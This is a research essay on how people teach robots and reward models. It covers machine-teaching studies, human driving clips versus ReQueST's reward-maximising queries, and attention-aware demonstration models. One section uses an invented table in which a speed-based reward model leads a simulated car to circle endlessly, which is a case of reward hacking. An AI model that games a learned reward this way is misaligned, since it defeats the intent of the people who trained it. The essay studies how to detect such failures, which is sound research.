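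In other experiments, Cakmak and Thomaz gave people vaguer advice, telling them to choose borderline cases, such as animals that the robot could easily confuse with polar bears. This improved early learning, but some people chose a panda. People see pandas as similar to polar bears, but the classifier used only the colours in the picture, so the panda wasn't a borderline case for it.

Cakmak and Lopes found a similar pattern in navigation. Only 5 of 40 people chose the best demonstrations unaided, compared with 17 of 40 who had read a short explanation of what makes a route informative. A common mistake was to assume that the longest route would be the most informative.

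*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) extends these findings to moving robots. Guidance improved the quality of novices' teaching by 79% for the skills they practised and 64% for new ones. Without guidance, people again tended to start with extreme examples, and most then varied the direction of their actions but not the size.

None of these experiments trained a reward model on people's judgements of clips, so the percentages don't apply to a system like DROPJ. The practical lesson probably still applies, because people needed only brief advice. For example, a driver could be asked to take each bend several times, braking a little later each time until the car leaves the road.

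### Errors that a driver won't find

Teaching a reward model well requires knowing both what is right and what the model has learned so far. A person knows what is right but can see little of what the model has learned, so even a careful driver in a simulator can leave the model open to reward hacking.

In the invented example below, a person drives in the first three clips and judges them. Two reward models learn from these judgments. One rewards speed, the other rewards reaching new road, and both subtract 20 for driving on grass.

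| Clip | Speed | New road | On grass | Score for speed | Score for new road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk driving | 10 | 10 | No | 10 | 10 |
| Slow driving | 4 | 4 | No | 4 | 4 |
| Running onto the grass | 8 | 8 | Yes | −12 | −12 |
| Circling on a wide stretch of road | 12 | 0 | No | 12 | 0 |

The two models give identical scores to everything the person drove, because a person who drives faster also gets further. More driving of the same kind won't distinguish them, and neither will an algorithm that picks the most uncertain pairs from these clips. But a car that plans with the speed model will drive in circles, because it can go fastest when it never has to slow down for a bend. The model predicts an 88% chance that a person would prefer circling to brisk driving.

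The driver in this example did include a mistake on purpose, but people can only demonstrate failures they can imagine, and few would think that the car might circle. ReQueST's reward-maximising queries would reveal this behaviour straight away.

An algorithm can search for errors but can't tell which ones matter. It might be equally unsure which side of a lay-by to park on and whether to brake for someone lying in the road. A person knows without any training data that the second question matters more, but information gain gives both the same score. ReQueST's realism penalty could even count against the second question, since recorded drives hardly ever include a person lying in the road. Brown and Niekum's best active learner did take the stakes into account, but only those implied by the reward functions it already rated as plausible.

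Kazantzidis and colleagues compared human driving with ReQueST's search in Car Racing. This environment is a poor test of what people know about rare dangers, because the worst that can happen is that the car drives on the grass.

### Combining the two

The face experiment suggests that a person could supply the first positive examples and leave the learner to test individual features. Suppose a type of face requires eight particular features out of sixteen. A random face has all eight with probability 1/256, so a learner that tries random faces needs about 256 labels to find its first positive example. It can then change each of the sixteen features in turn, for a total of about 272 labels. If a person starts by showing two suitable faces that differ in every irrelevant feature, the learner only has to test the eight features they share, and the total is 10 labels.

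Cakmak and Thomaz proposed this design because people were good at choosing positive examples and bad at keeping track of the rest. They didn't test it in that study, but their earlier experiment in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* had human teachers and a learner share the choice of examples, with promising results.

For reward models, the equivalent is to start with human driving and follow it with reward-maximising queries. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggested combining DROPJ with ReQueST in this way, but it remains a proposal. The closest test is by Palan, Shevchuk and colleagues, who trained a robot arm first on demonstrations and then on human comparisons. Their work supports letting a person go first, but their algorithm chose queries to reduce uncertainty, not to find reward hacking.

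Another approach is to show people what the learner doesn't know so that they can choose better examples themselves. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had a robot use gestures to ask about a demonstration, reasoning that its questions would reveal where its model was uncertain. In the face experiment, 16 of the 80 unguided participants discovered a similar method themselves, testing the robot on new faces and teaching it the ones it wasn't sure about, although this took a lot of time.

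Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, provide the best recent test. Their example is a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

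$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance to the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations. An important feature that got little attention ($\theta_i = 5$, $\beta_i = 0.1$) therefore looks the same as a minor one that got plenty ($\theta_i = 0.5$, $\beta_i = 1$).

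The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than without guidance or after only watching the robot. The method recovered the reward significantly better than random queries did.

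This is good evidence that a specific explanation works better than leaving people to spot the problem. But the robot can only ask about features on a list that a designer or a language model supplies in advance. If "new road" weren't on the list, the robot couldn't ask about it, and the circling car would go unnoticed.

People also need help to see whether their feedback worked. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent in a grid game and then decided whether to accept the updated version. They tended to assume their feedback had improved the agent, but they judged updates more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in the situation where the two differed most in score. The program found that situation using the game's true scoring rule, which isn't available when the reward is still being learned. A practical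 version would need another measure, such as how differently the two agents act.

A simulator could also show drivers the reward model's predictions as they drive. Rahtz and colleagues built such a display to check their models by hand, but didn't use it to collect training data, and nobody in the studies described here has measured whether it would lead to better clips. The display would show a driver that the predicted reward stays high while the car cuts across the grass. It wouldn't reveal the circling problem unless the driver happened to drive in a circle, so it would work better if it also replayed the plan that currently has the highest predicted reward.
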